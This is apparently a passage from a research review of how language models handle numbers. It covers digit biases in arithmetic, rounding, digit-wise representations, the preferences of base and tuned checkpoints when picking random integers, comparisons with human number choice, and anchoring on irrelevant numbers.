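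| Gemma2-9B, equations | 11.04% | 10.98% | 2.14% | +0.29 |

Pruning the neurons reduced the share of 1s in all 16 combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose in 11, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The average gain was about 0.16 percentage points. Some corrections fit the explanation well. One model had correctly reduced an equation to 366k = 5,856 but gave the answer as 161. After pruning, it gave the correct answer, 16. But pruning also made many correct answers wrong. On linear equations, it corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 percentage points, so about 4.4% of answers must have gone from right to wrong.

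The fall in the number of 1s is almost guaranteed, since the researchers switched off neurons they had selected for raising the probability of 1. The corrected answers are better evidence that the neurons cause errors, but any disturbance to a model will turn some wrong answers into right ones. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how many corrections to expect by chance.

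Pruning tests only the link between the neurons and the output. The evidence linking the training text to the neurons is still correlational, and Shao and colleagues say they do not claim that the corpus causes the bias. Showing that it does would require retraining a model on text with rebalanced digits.

Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-J 6B was more accurate at arithmetic when the terms appeared more often in its training data. One interpretation was that the model was recalling sums rather than computing them. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) describe this finding but argue that recall can't fully explain the accuracy of newer models. Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums right when it adds seven two-digit numbers, and there are around 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than any training text could contain.

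### Round numbers in human text

The other regularity is that round whole numbers appear more often than the numbers near them. In the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of British English, the number 100 occurs about 17 times as often as the average number near it, and 1,000 about 280 times as often. Woodin and Lorson examined every number in that corpus and in a large American one, and found that the excess of round numbers grows as numbers get larger. Rounding explains only part of the excess, because people also set round targets, sell goods in round quantities and put round numbers in product names.

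The linguist Krifka proposed that round number words tend to have approximate meanings when people use them to measure or count. People read "one hundred" more loosely than "one hundred and three". Another linguist, Lasersohn, used the term "pragmatic halo" for the values that a number can acceptably stand for. For example, someone who reports that 200 people were at a meeting has not misled anyone if there were 197 or 204.

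*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models express doubt, reviews several reasons why speakers round numbers. A round number is simpler, and the listener may not need the exact one. People also round to commit themselves to less when they don't know the exact value. Rounding 52 to "50" is usually acceptable, but saying "52" when the value is 50 can seem misleading.

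Studies disagree about whether readers interpret round numbers as approximate. *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) found that words such as "about" occur more often with round numbers, and that readers took round numbers as approximate even without such a word. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, argue that people know speakers round but still interpret the numbers exactly. This disagreement matters more for people reading a model's answers than for training, because a model learns from what people write, and people write round numbers for quantities that are not round.

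### Would a model trained on text round when it is unsure?

Suppose that a share $u$ of writers round and the rest give the exact figure. A model that imitated them perfectly would have the answer distribution

$$P(n) = (1 - u)\,E(n) + u\,R(n)$$

where $E(n)$ is the probability that the exact figure is $n$ and $R(n)$ is the probability that the rounded figure is $n$.

Suppose an event's attendance could have been any number from 430 to 469, all equally likely given what the model has learned, and 30% of writers round to the nearest 50. The other 70% report the exact number, which gives each of the 40 numbers a probability of 0.70 / 40, or 1.75%. The writers who round all write 450, raising its total probability to 31.75%. Greedy decoding would produce 450, since no other number has a probability above 2%.

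If the event is well documented and the training text makes it certain that 443 people came, the same writers' habits give 443 a probability of 70% and 450 a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding writes 443. The model is exact here but rounds when the attendance is uncertain, even though $u$ is the same and the model has no separate signal of its own uncertainty. This happens because uncertainty spreads the probability of exact answers over many numbers, while the rounded answers still fall on the same number.

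A model could also learn that $u$ varies. Someone who guesses the size of a crowd rounds more than someone who counted tickets, and a model might infer from the context which kind of writer it is imitating. It would then round more when the text suggests the writer is guessing, regardless of what it has learned about the event. An experimenter could separate the two mechanisms by keeping the quantity fixed and changing only the described source, from "a passer-by" to "the box office".

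Confirming the hypothesis would require quantities whose true values don't cluster on round numbers, and a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on roundness. The test would use the whole answer distribution rather than greedy answers. Base checkpoints are better suited to it, because Ansari found that they don't avoid round numbers even when choosing at random. If the hypothesis is right, the probability on round numbers should rise with uncertainty, even among quantities of similar size. The round numbers that models produce most often should also be the ones common in their training text, and rounding should be coarser at higher magnitudes.

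Counting tasks come closest to meeting these conditions. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, gave four commercial and open models lists of items separated by a vertical bar and asked how many items there were. They chose the list lengths partly to avoid the models' known tendency to reply with rounded counts. Because the experimenter sets the true count in these tasks, an excess of round answers can't come from the quantities themselves.

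The same benchmark could test whether uncertainty causes the rounding. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of item, even though the lists had the same lengths. For OpenAI's o3, it differed by about 40 percentage points between the easiest and hardest of six categories, which included cities, chemicals and emojis. If models round when unsure, they should give more round counts for the hard categories than for the easy ones. Equal rates of rounding would mean that the model has a fixed tendency to round.

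### Everyday sums with exact answers

People also round to save effort, for example by working out a 20% tip on a $61 bill as 20% of $60. *StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about shopping baskets, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips. Each question asked roughly how much something would cost, and the instructions encouraged estimation over exact calculation. One option was the exact value, one was a good approximation within 20% of it, and the other two were wrong by at least 60% and at least 150%.

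The five models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Tseng and colleagues classed a reply as exact if it showed signs of exact calculation or the use of a tool. They published overall totals and a breakdown by topic, which do not agree for three of the models:

| Model | Exact, overall total | Exact, sum over topics | Good approximation, overall total | Good approximation, sum over topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
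| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 514 | 806 | 445 | 185 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 637 | 362 | 151 | 229 |
| Dream-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 469 | 448 | 177 | 154 |
| Mamba-GPT-3B | 459 | 459 | 174 | 174 |

The precise counts are therefore unreliable, but exact calculation is the largest category for every model in both versions. When the models did approximate, they usually calculated the exact value first and then rounded it, so rounding saved no work.

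Tseng and colleagues also removed parameters that are active in exact arithmetic. Most of the models then did as well or better on StreetMath but scored far worse on a standard set of school word problems. The researchers suggest that circuits for exact arithmetic interfere with estimation. But random guessing would pick the good approximation 250 times in 1,000, and four of the five models scored below that overall. If removing the parameters made those models guess instead of calculate, their scores would have risen even though they were no better at estimating.

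These results count against the idea that models approximate to save effort, at least in models this small. They provide little evidence about whether models round when they don't know the exact number, because every question contained all the numbers needed to answer it. The imitation hypothesis predicts an exact answer when a model can compute the total of a shopping basket, just as it does for the well-documented event above.

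The same study trained linear probes to detect whether a number was within one of a multiple of 10. For numbers written in digits, the probes were right 97% to 99.9% of the time. For numbers written in words, the probes on three of the models were right 68% to 70% of the time. Always answering "no" would be right about 70% of the time, since only numbers ending in 9, 0 or 1 qualify. The models' hidden states therefore contain plenty of information about roundness when the last digit is visible, but the linear probes found none in those three models when the numbers were written in words.

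### Numbers as digits in base 10

Levy and Geva argue that models represent a number as separate digits, and their first evidence is the pattern of errors in addition. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. A noisy calculation with quantities should produce near misses such as 831 or 834, but models are more likely to write 633 or 823. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 20 numbers.

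Llama 3 8B also appeared to compare numbers digit by digit. It chose the larger of two numbers correctly 94% of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 97% when they differed only in the tens and 92% when they differed only in the hundreds. If it compared the numbers by size, a difference in the hundreds should have been by far the easiest to judge. Yuchi and colleagues found that numbers close in size were harder to compare, but one number in each of their pairs was in scientific notation, so the model could not match the digits place by place.

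To look for the digits in the hidden states, Levy and Geva trained probes that place each digit $t$ on a circle, in base $b$, at the point

$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos(2\pi t / b),\ \sin(2\pi t / b)\right]$$

In base 10, the circle puts 9 next to 0. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the first 2,000 whole numbers and tested on the other 200. They recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral-7B. Base 5 came next, at 67% and 72%, and no other base tested exceeded 16%. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, almost never gave the right number. Splitting text into tokens can't alone explain the digits, because Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 999.

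Levy and Geva also changed the digits inside the network. They gave Llama 3 8B a prompt such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn it into a 2 and the answer into 325. The model wrote the exact number intended in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Edits along a straight line, which treat the number as a quantity, succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the network may hold other representations of the same number.

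In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that models assign to the tokens for 0 to 999 before any layer processes them. Their probe combines waves of many lengths, whereas Levy and Geva's uses one circle at a time, and it recovered the whole value almost perfectly in nearly every model. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which does arithmetic well but whose vectors do not show the wave pattern. Whole values are therefore available to most of these models, at least at the input, but the errors Levy and Geva found suggest that later calculations often work on the digits separately.

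Handling a number's digits separately produces different errors from rounding. Getting one digit of 833 wrong can give 823 or 633, which are as precise as the right answer but can be far from it. Rounding gives 830 or 800, which end in zeros and stay fairly close. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the final digits of wrong answers are correct or zero. Most of Llama 3 8B's mistakes in long sums were off by an exact multiple of 10, which leaves the final digit correct, so they were digit errors rather than rounding.

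## Picking a number when no answer is better than another

A request for a random whole number from 1 to 30 has no correct answer, so a model without preferences would give each integer a probability of 1/30. Any departure from that is a preference for particular numbers. When a model answers questions about sums or county statistics, an uneven spread of digits may instead come from faulty arithmetic or partial knowledge of the correct answers.

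Ansari compared the base and tuned checkpoints of open models with up to 8 billion parameters on this task, prompting them for a random integer between 1 and N and nothing else. N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

### Computing the distribution without sampling

Earlier studies asked a model the same question repeatedly, often about 100 times per setting, and counted the replies. A hundred replies are too few to measure rare answers. An integer with a true probability of 1% will be missing from 37% of such experiments, so its absence is weak evidence that the model avoids it. Ansari instead used token probabilities and the probability of stopping to compute the probability of every integer in the range.

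A small example shows why the stopping probability matters. Suppose a model with one token per digit begins its answer with 1 half of the time. After the 1, it stops with probability 0.02 and writes a 7 with probability 0.60. After 17, it stops with probability 0.99. Then

$$P(1) = 0.50 \times 0.02 = 0.01 \qquad P(17) = 0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.99 \approx 0.30$$

Without the stopping factor, the calculated probability of 1 would be 0.50, and 1 would look like the model's most common answer even though the model almost never gives it. The model counts as having stopped if it produces an end-of-text token, an end-of-turn marker or a new line.

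Ansari also added together the probabilities of each number's two spellings, with and without a leading space. A model uses one or the other depending on whether the prompt ends at the start of a turn or in the middle of a line, so scoring only one can give a plausible but wrong distribution.

The probabilities of all the integers in the range add up to the share of replies that contain only a valid number. Ansari dropped any checkpoint with a share below 10%. The tuned Mistral-7B almost never stopped right after its number, and the tuned gemma-2-2b stopped there in under 3% of replies. Without these two models, 15 pairs of base and tuned checkpoints remained.

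The two checkpoints in a pair need different prompts. Ansari gave the base checkpoint two solved examples, with the answers 4 and 9, followed by the real question and "A:", so that a number was the natural next thing to write. For the tuned checkpoint, Ansari put the question in its usual chat format and began the reply with "Answer: ", because a tuned model may otherwise start with something other than a number. Without that opening, Qwen3-0.6B started with "Sure" 41% of the time.

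To check the method, Ansari drew 5,000 ordinary replies from Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7. The most common answer, 15, made up 58.7% of the valid replies, compared with a computed 57.9%. This supports the method, but only for one model at one setting.

### Fifteen pairs of checkpoints

In all 15 pairs, the tuned checkpoint was further from an even spread than the base checkpoint. Eight of the pairs at N = 30 were:

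| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 0.031 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 | 0.069 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 0.178 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
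| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 0.038 | 0.190 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 | 0.084 | 0.035 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

The distance is the total variation distance from an even spread. With 30 integers it can't exceed 0.967, the value for a model that always gives the same answer. The tuned gemma-3-4b is within 0.001 of that limit. At the other extreme, the base OLMo-2-7B gives its most likely integer a probability of only 0.045, compared with 0.033 for an even spread.

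The size of the change varies a lot between models, with 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.831 for gemma-3-4b. Some base checkpoints were already uneven, especially Qwen2.5-1.5B and two of the Qwen3 models, so post-training is not the only source of the preferences.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had earlier found an effect in the same direction by collecting 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10 from each of several versions of Llama 3.1. The base checkpoints gave 7 slightly more often than any other number, and all four post-trained versions gave it much more often than the base checkpoints did. The answers of the 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than those of the 8-billion-parameter models, both before and after post-training.

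### Truncated sampling is not the cause

A decoder can also make answers less varied. Many systems use nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a set total probability, often 0.95.

Ansari's main figures use the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, without truncation. Applying top-p at 0.95 to the same distributions at N = 30 raised the distance from uniform by a median of 0.035 and by 0.082 at most, while tuning raised it by more than 0.4 in 10 of the 15 pairs. The effect of top-p should be small, because at 0.95 it never discards more than 5% of the probability at any token.

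Truncation mattered more in one case, when Qwen3-0.6B wrote the opening of its own reply at a temperature of 0.7. On one computer, top-p raised the probability of the most likely integer from 0.58 to 0.80 and cut the number of possible answers from 30 to 5. On a second computer with a different number format, the same settings left 11 possible answers, because tiny rounding differences changed which tokens fell just inside the cut-off.

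### Round numbers, endpoints and odd numbers

To see which integers lose probability, Ansari compared the share that a model gives to a set of integers with the share that an even spread would give it. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The endpoints 1 and N are left out of the two sets of round numbers. The figures are medians over 16 base results and 33 tuned results, since most tuned checkpoints ran both with and without the opened reply:

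| | N = 20 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10, base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10, tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5, base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Other multiples of 5, tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| The number 1 against the average interior integer, base | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| The number 1 against the average interior integer, tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
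| Odd against even, base | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Odd against even, tuned | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

Base checkpoints pick multiples of 10 about as often as uniform random choice would, but tuned models almost never pick them. Ansari concludes that tuning, not pretraining, makes models avoid round numbers.

Part of the fall is simple arithmetic, however. When a model puts most of its probability on one integer, all the others lose, whether they are round or not. If the remaining probability is evenly spread, each of the other integers keeps a fraction

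$$1 - \frac{TV}{1 - 1/N}$$

of its fair share, where $TV$ is the distance from uniform. The median tuned distances are 0.739 at N = 30 and 0.842 at N = 100, which gives fractions of 0.24 and 0.15. The 0.16 for other multiples of 5 at N = 100 is therefore about what concentration alone would produce, and does not show that tuned models avoid them.

Multiples of 10 fall below these levels, but a model with several favourites would pick the other numbers even less often. If a model had six favourites at N = 30, none of them 10 or 20, the fraction would drop from 0.24 to 0.08, close to the observed 0.06. That range also includes only two multiples of 10.

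The results at N = 100 are more convincing. There are nine interior multiples of 10 and ten other multiples of 5, so if tuned models only concentrated their picks on numbers outside both sets, both ratios should fall about equally. Instead, the ratio for multiples of 10 falls to 0.00 and the ratio for other multiples of 5 falls to 0.16. A preference for odd numbers could explain some of this difference, because the other multiples of 5 are all odd, but that preference is only about twofold. Tuned models therefore probably avoid multiples of 10, though not all of the drop from 0.92 to 0.00 is specific to round numbers. Removing each model's favourites and recalculating the ratios would give a better estimate of how much is.

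The result is clearer for the endpoints, partly because the base checkpoints already avoid them. Across the five ranges, the median base checkpoint gives 1 and N 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average integer in between. After tuning, the median ratio is below 0.001 at every range. If a model had one favourite number and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others, the ratio would still be about 0.2 at N = 30, so the tuned models avoid the endpoints far more than a single favourite would explain.

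The preference for odd numbers is weaker and harder to measure. At N = 5, 3 is both the usual favourite and the only odd number between the endpoints, so the tuned models' apparent preference for odd numbers, which is more than fourfold, may partly be a preference for 3. For the comparison in the table, Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite integer. At N = 100, 27 of the 33 tuned results then leaned towards odd numbers, and all 16 base results leaned slightly the same way. At N = 20 and N = 30, only 21 of the tuned results did, which could easily be chance.

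At N = 30, a preference for prime numbers might produce almost the same results, because the only odd non-primes left after these exclusions are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. Ansari leaves open whether models favor primes or avoid multiples of 3.

### Which integer a model settles on

Tuned models mostly share a favourite number when the range is small but agree less when it is larger, so post-training does not simply teach every model the same number. At N = 5, 3 was the favourite in 30 of the 33 tuned results, and at N = 10, 7 was the favourite in 28. At larger ranges, the most common favourites were 14 at N = 20, 17 at N = 30 and 42 at N = 100, and none of them led in more than 42% of the results.

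A base checkpoint's favourite number is also a poor predictor of the tuned model's answer. Only three of the 15 pairs had the same favourite at N = 30 before and after tuning. The base gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less than a uniform share of the probability, while the tuned version almost always answered 17. Qwen3-1.7B's base checkpoint favoured 17, but its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 almost none. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs and lowered it in five.

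One plausible reason is that many base distributions are so flat that several integers are nearly tied for most likely. A small difference in the post-training data could then decide which one becomes the most likely. This is hard to check because developers have not published the post-training data for most of these models. It also would not explain Qwen3-1.7B, whose base checkpoint already had a clear favourite.

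In 13 of the 15 pairs, the tuned model's favourite at N = 30 was 14, 15 or 17. The models seem to favour numbers near the middle other than 10 and 20, though their exact favourites differ.

Answers also stay concentrated when the prompt rules out the model's most common number. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* told GPT-4o not to pick 42, and the model never did, but it gave 37 in 52% of its replies.

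### How people choose

People are not good at this task either. In the classic study, *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (1976), Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they added the results of three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had said 7, as Ansari reports. Only 2.2% of people said 1, according to *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (Grigoriev, 2024), a review of research on how people produce random numbers.

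Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. The numbers 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and even numbers and multiples of 3 belong to familiar groups, which leaves 7. Their other experiments support the idea that 7 has no fixed appeal. The writer Ian Leslie recounts that only about 17% of people chose it when the range was 6 to 15. The share was also about 17% when the experimenter had just mentioned 7 as an example. Wording also matters. In a later experiment by Kubovy, asking for the first "one-digit number" instead of the first "digit" raised the share of people who said 1 from 2.2% to 18.0%.

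People avoid the ends of a range even when they are guessing the result of a random draw. Teigen (2025), in *Det magiske tallet syv*, recalls asking students to predict which of 12 numbered slips he would pull from a hat. They avoided 1 and 12, and most said 7. When he offered a small prize, even more said 7, and nobody chose 1, 10, 11 or 12.

The models share some of these habits. They avoid endpoints, and the tuned ones lean towards odd numbers at N = 100. But they do not avoid the midpoint in the same way. Nearly every tuned model favours 3, the midpoint, in the range from 1 to 5.

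People, like language models, may avoid round numbers, although Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't cover this and Ansari found no human counterpart in the studies he cites. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, describes a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The opposite can happen when the question changes. Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people for numbers they thought others would produce, and multiples of 10 and 100 were among the most common answers.

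Even if models learn their preferences from people, imitation does not explain how strong those preferences become. The excess of 7s alone puts the human distribution at least 0.18 from an even spread. For integers from 1 to 10, the median distance is 0.19 for Ansari's base results and 0.74 for the tuned ones. The base checkpoints are about as uneven as people, or slightly less so, while the tuned checkpoints are far more uneven. GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of 200 replies for that range. The comparison with people is rough because they were asked for the first number that came to mind, while the models were asked for a random one.

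The overall frequency of numbers in text cannot explain the favourites. As Coronado-Blázquez points out, a model that followed Benford's law would pick 1 most often, but 1 is among the answers that models give least. The favourites more likely come from the small part of the training text in which people pick random numbers or write about doing so. The models that Shao and colleagues tested wrote too many 1s in arithmetic, so the same kind of model can favour a digit in one task and avoid it in another.

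Tuned models, like people, tend to avoid repeats when they write several random numbers. Grigoriev describes an experiment in which 70% of people wrote 25 random digits without immediately repeating one, though only about 8% of truly random sequences have no such repeats. West and Potts asked models for ten random integers from 0 to 10. Tuned models most often produced ten different numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 650 attempts. The base checkpoints most often repeated three numbers, as a true random source does. Writing ten numbers at once made the overall frequencies more even, but in the tuned models this was mainly because they avoided repeats.

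### Seven languages, larger models and reasoning

Coronado-Blázquez collected 75,600 replies from six models in seven languages, with 100 for each combination of model, language, range and temperature. The favourite was usually 3 for the range from 1 to 5 and 7 for 1 to 10. For 1 to 100, the most popular answers were 37, 47 and 73. These results closely match Ansari's only for the smaller ranges, since Ansari's tuned models favoured 42 most often at N = 100.

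The language of the prompt changed both which number the models favoured and how often they chose it. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 in every English reply, but in 80% of Russian replies, 54% of Spanish ones and 34% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 8B preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. When choosing from 1 to 5 in Japanese, Gemini 2.0 mostly picked 1, an exception to the usual avoidance of endpoints. A single fixed ranking of the integers can't explain these differences, since the task is the same in every language. The results fit the idea that models learn what a random number looks like from the text of each language, but differences in post-training between languages could have the same effect.

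Larger commercial models have strong favourites too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked five more models for a number from 1 to 100, 200 times each:

| Model | Favourite | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |

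GPT-5.4 varied much more than the others, giving 59 different integers. Picking uniformly at random would give about 87 in 200 draws, so its answers were still uneven. DeepSeek-chat's most common answer was an endpoint, which none of the median figures for small open models would suggest. No base checkpoints were available for the commercial models, so these counts don't show how much of the concentration came from post-training.

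Reasoning before answering did not help much in Coronado-Blázquez's experiment. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave slightly more varied answers than most other models, but they were still far from evenly distributed. It sometimes reasoned for several minutes about one random number. In more than 60% of cases it proposed running a Python function, which it could not do, and in about 30% it considered using personal details such as a birthday or phone number. Sometimes it settled on one number in its reasoning and then wrote a different one.

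### How far the result reaches

Ansari's probabilities are exact only for the token sequences scored. Even if a tokenizer has a single token for 17, a model can write 1 and then 7 as two tokens, and the method leaves out the probability of that sequence. Nobody has measured how large it is. Ansari also relied mainly on one English prompt, although Coronado-Blázquez's results show that the language matters, and Kubovy's show that small changes in wording affect people's answers. For the Qwen3 models, Ansari switched off the reasoning they normally do before answering.

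The difference in prompt format between base and tuned checkpoints is a more serious concern. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* controlled for this by keeping the prompt fixed while adding the tuning changes to the network's weights in steps. In both models tested, the answers on other random-choice tasks moved further from the requested distribution as the changes grew, so the prompt format can't explain the whole effect.

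None of this shows that a tuned model will avoid round numbers when it estimates a quantity. 50 can seem like a careless answer to a request for a random number from 1 to 100, but it is a natural answer to a question about how many people were in a room. The same model could therefore give 50 almost no probability in the first case and a high probability in the second. A researcher could test this by asking one tuned model both questions over the same range and computing the two answer distributions with Ansari's method. If the probability of 50 is low only for the random choice, the avoidance is specific to that task.

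## An irrelevant number placed before a factual question

The prompts in the random-choice experiments contained few numbers apart from the ends of the range. Everyday prompts often contain others, and any of them, even an irrelevant one, can act as an anchor. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in people in 1974. One common explanation is that people start from the number they have just seen and adjust it too little. A language model could show the same pattern for other reasons, such as a tendency to repeat numbers from its prompt.

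### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers ask the same question after a low number and after a high one. The anchoring index is the difference between the two answers divided by the difference between the two anchors. Many quantities span several powers of ten, so some studies use logarithms:

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{answer}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{answer}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

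Suppose a river is 100 km long and the anchors are 150 km (1.5 times the true length) and about 67 km (the true length divided by 1.5). The high anchor is then 2.25 times the low one. If a model answers 110 km after the high anchor and 100 km after the low one, the index is ln(1.1) / ln(2.25), or about 0.12. On a log scale, the answers differ by about 12% as much as the anchors do. An index of 0 means the two answers were the same, and 1 means they differed by the same ratio as the anchors. The index is negative if the high anchor led to the lower answer.

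Logarithms limit the effect of extreme answers. If the model had answered 10,000 km after the high anchor and 100 km after the low one, the index would be 5.7, but with plain differences it would be 119. Neither version measures each anchor's separate effect. If both anchors raised the answer by 50%, the index would be 0, so researchers usually ask the question without an anchor as well.

### A slot machine before the question

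Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, used anchors unrelated to the question. In one prompt, the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" comes before a question about how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They took 50 questions and their anchors from a public collection of anchoring experiments on people. Each model received every question with no anchor, with a low anchor and with a high anchor. The anchors for the Gandhi question were 64 and 79.

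Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability each model assigned to nine candidate answers, rather than having the models write their own. For the question about Gandhi, the candidates were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 (the correct answer) and 79. The study covered three Llama models and three Qwen models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The three from each family were a base checkpoint, an instruction-tuned checkpoint and a distilled model, which had further training on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled Qwen model comes from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, so its pretraining differs from that of the other two Qwen models.

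They measure anchoring as the total variation distance between a model's nine probabilities with and without the slot-machine sentence. They define certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities without the sentence. For accuracy, they compare the mean of the nine candidates, weighted by those probabilities, with the true value.

The anchors had less effect on questions where the model was more certain. In a regression on all six models, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a decrease of about 0.04 in the distance. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the regression included certainty, so the anchors affected confident wrong answers about as much as confident right ones. The main findings also held in a larger set of 99 questions. The instruction-tuned Qwen model was a partial exception, because its shifts were also related to the size of its errors.

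Arithmetic alone could explain part of the link between a model's certainty and the size of the anchor's effect. Suppose that mentioning a number multiplies its odds by five. If all nine candidates start out equally likely, the anchor's probability rises by 27 percentage points, from 0.11 to 0.38. If the model instead gives another candidate a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally, the anchor's probability rises by only about 2 points, from 0.006 to 0.03. This is true whether or not the favoured answer is correct. The pattern could therefore arise without the model taking account of its own confidence.

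### Base and tuned checkpoints

In the pooled results, the link between certainty and resistance was close to zero for the base checkpoints and much steeper for the tuned and distilled models. The results for individual models are less consistent. The last two columns of the table show how often the mean answer moved towards the anchor:

| Model | Change in distance per standard deviation of certainty | Towards low anchor | Towards high anchor |
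|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.055 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | −0.066 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −0.023 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled | −0.017 | 74% | 90% |

Instruction tuning hardly changed the slope for Llama but made it almost four times as steep for Qwen, so the evidence that instruction tuning strengthens the link comes mainly from the Qwen models. Owusu and Feldman explain that the pooled result for the base checkpoints is weak because the two models' certainty scores are on different scales.

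The scoring method may contribute to that mismatch. It averages the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens. Qwen splits 78 into two tokens, so averaging takes the square root of each two-digit candidate's probability before rescaling. If one candidate had a probability of 0.80 and the other eight had 0.025 each, the recorded certainty would be 0.41. It would remain 0.80 for a model that wrote each candidate as a single token.

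Base checkpoints' answers moved towards the anchor in at least 92% of cases, so anchoring can arise without post-training. This may be because numbers in ordinary text often recur soon after their first mention, so a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to a recently mentioned number. Testing this would require retraining a model on text in which numbers recur less often.

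The instruction-tuned models moved towards high anchors in 78% and 86% of cases, but towards low ones in only 64% and 50%. Low anchors changed the tuned Qwen model's probabilities, but its mean answer moved towards them only as often as chance would produce. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that in such cases the distance they measure may reflect general instability instead of anchoring.

High anchors also changed the probabilities more than low ones did. This was true of all six models, though the difference was statistically clear in only four. The reason may be that the high anchors were more believable. In the Gandhi question, the high anchor (79) is one year from the right answer, while the low anchor (64) is 14 years from it. The regressions control for certainty and accuracy, but not for the distance between each anchor and the right answer.

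### When the anchor is one of the possible answers

The candidate answers to the Gandhi question include both anchors, so it is hard to tell whether the model changed its estimate or repeated a number from the prompt. The sentence about the slot machine puts "64" in the prompt, which could make the model more likely to write "64" without affecting any other answer.

Suppose that a model's mean answer is 76 and that it gives 64 a probability of 0.02. After the slot-machine sentence, the probability of 64 rises to 0.22 and the probabilities of all other answers fall in proportion. The total variation distance is 0.20 and the mean drops to about 73.6, so both of Owusu and Feldman's measures would indicate anchoring. But the probability of 67 relative to 78 is unchanged. If the model had instead come to think that Gandhi died younger, 67 and 70 should have become more probable relative to 77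 and 78.

To separate these explanations, researchers could remove both anchors from the list, rescale the other seven probabilities and calculate the shift again. A shift among the remaining candidates would be evidence that the estimate itself had moved. If only the anchor's probability changed, repetition would be enough to explain the results.

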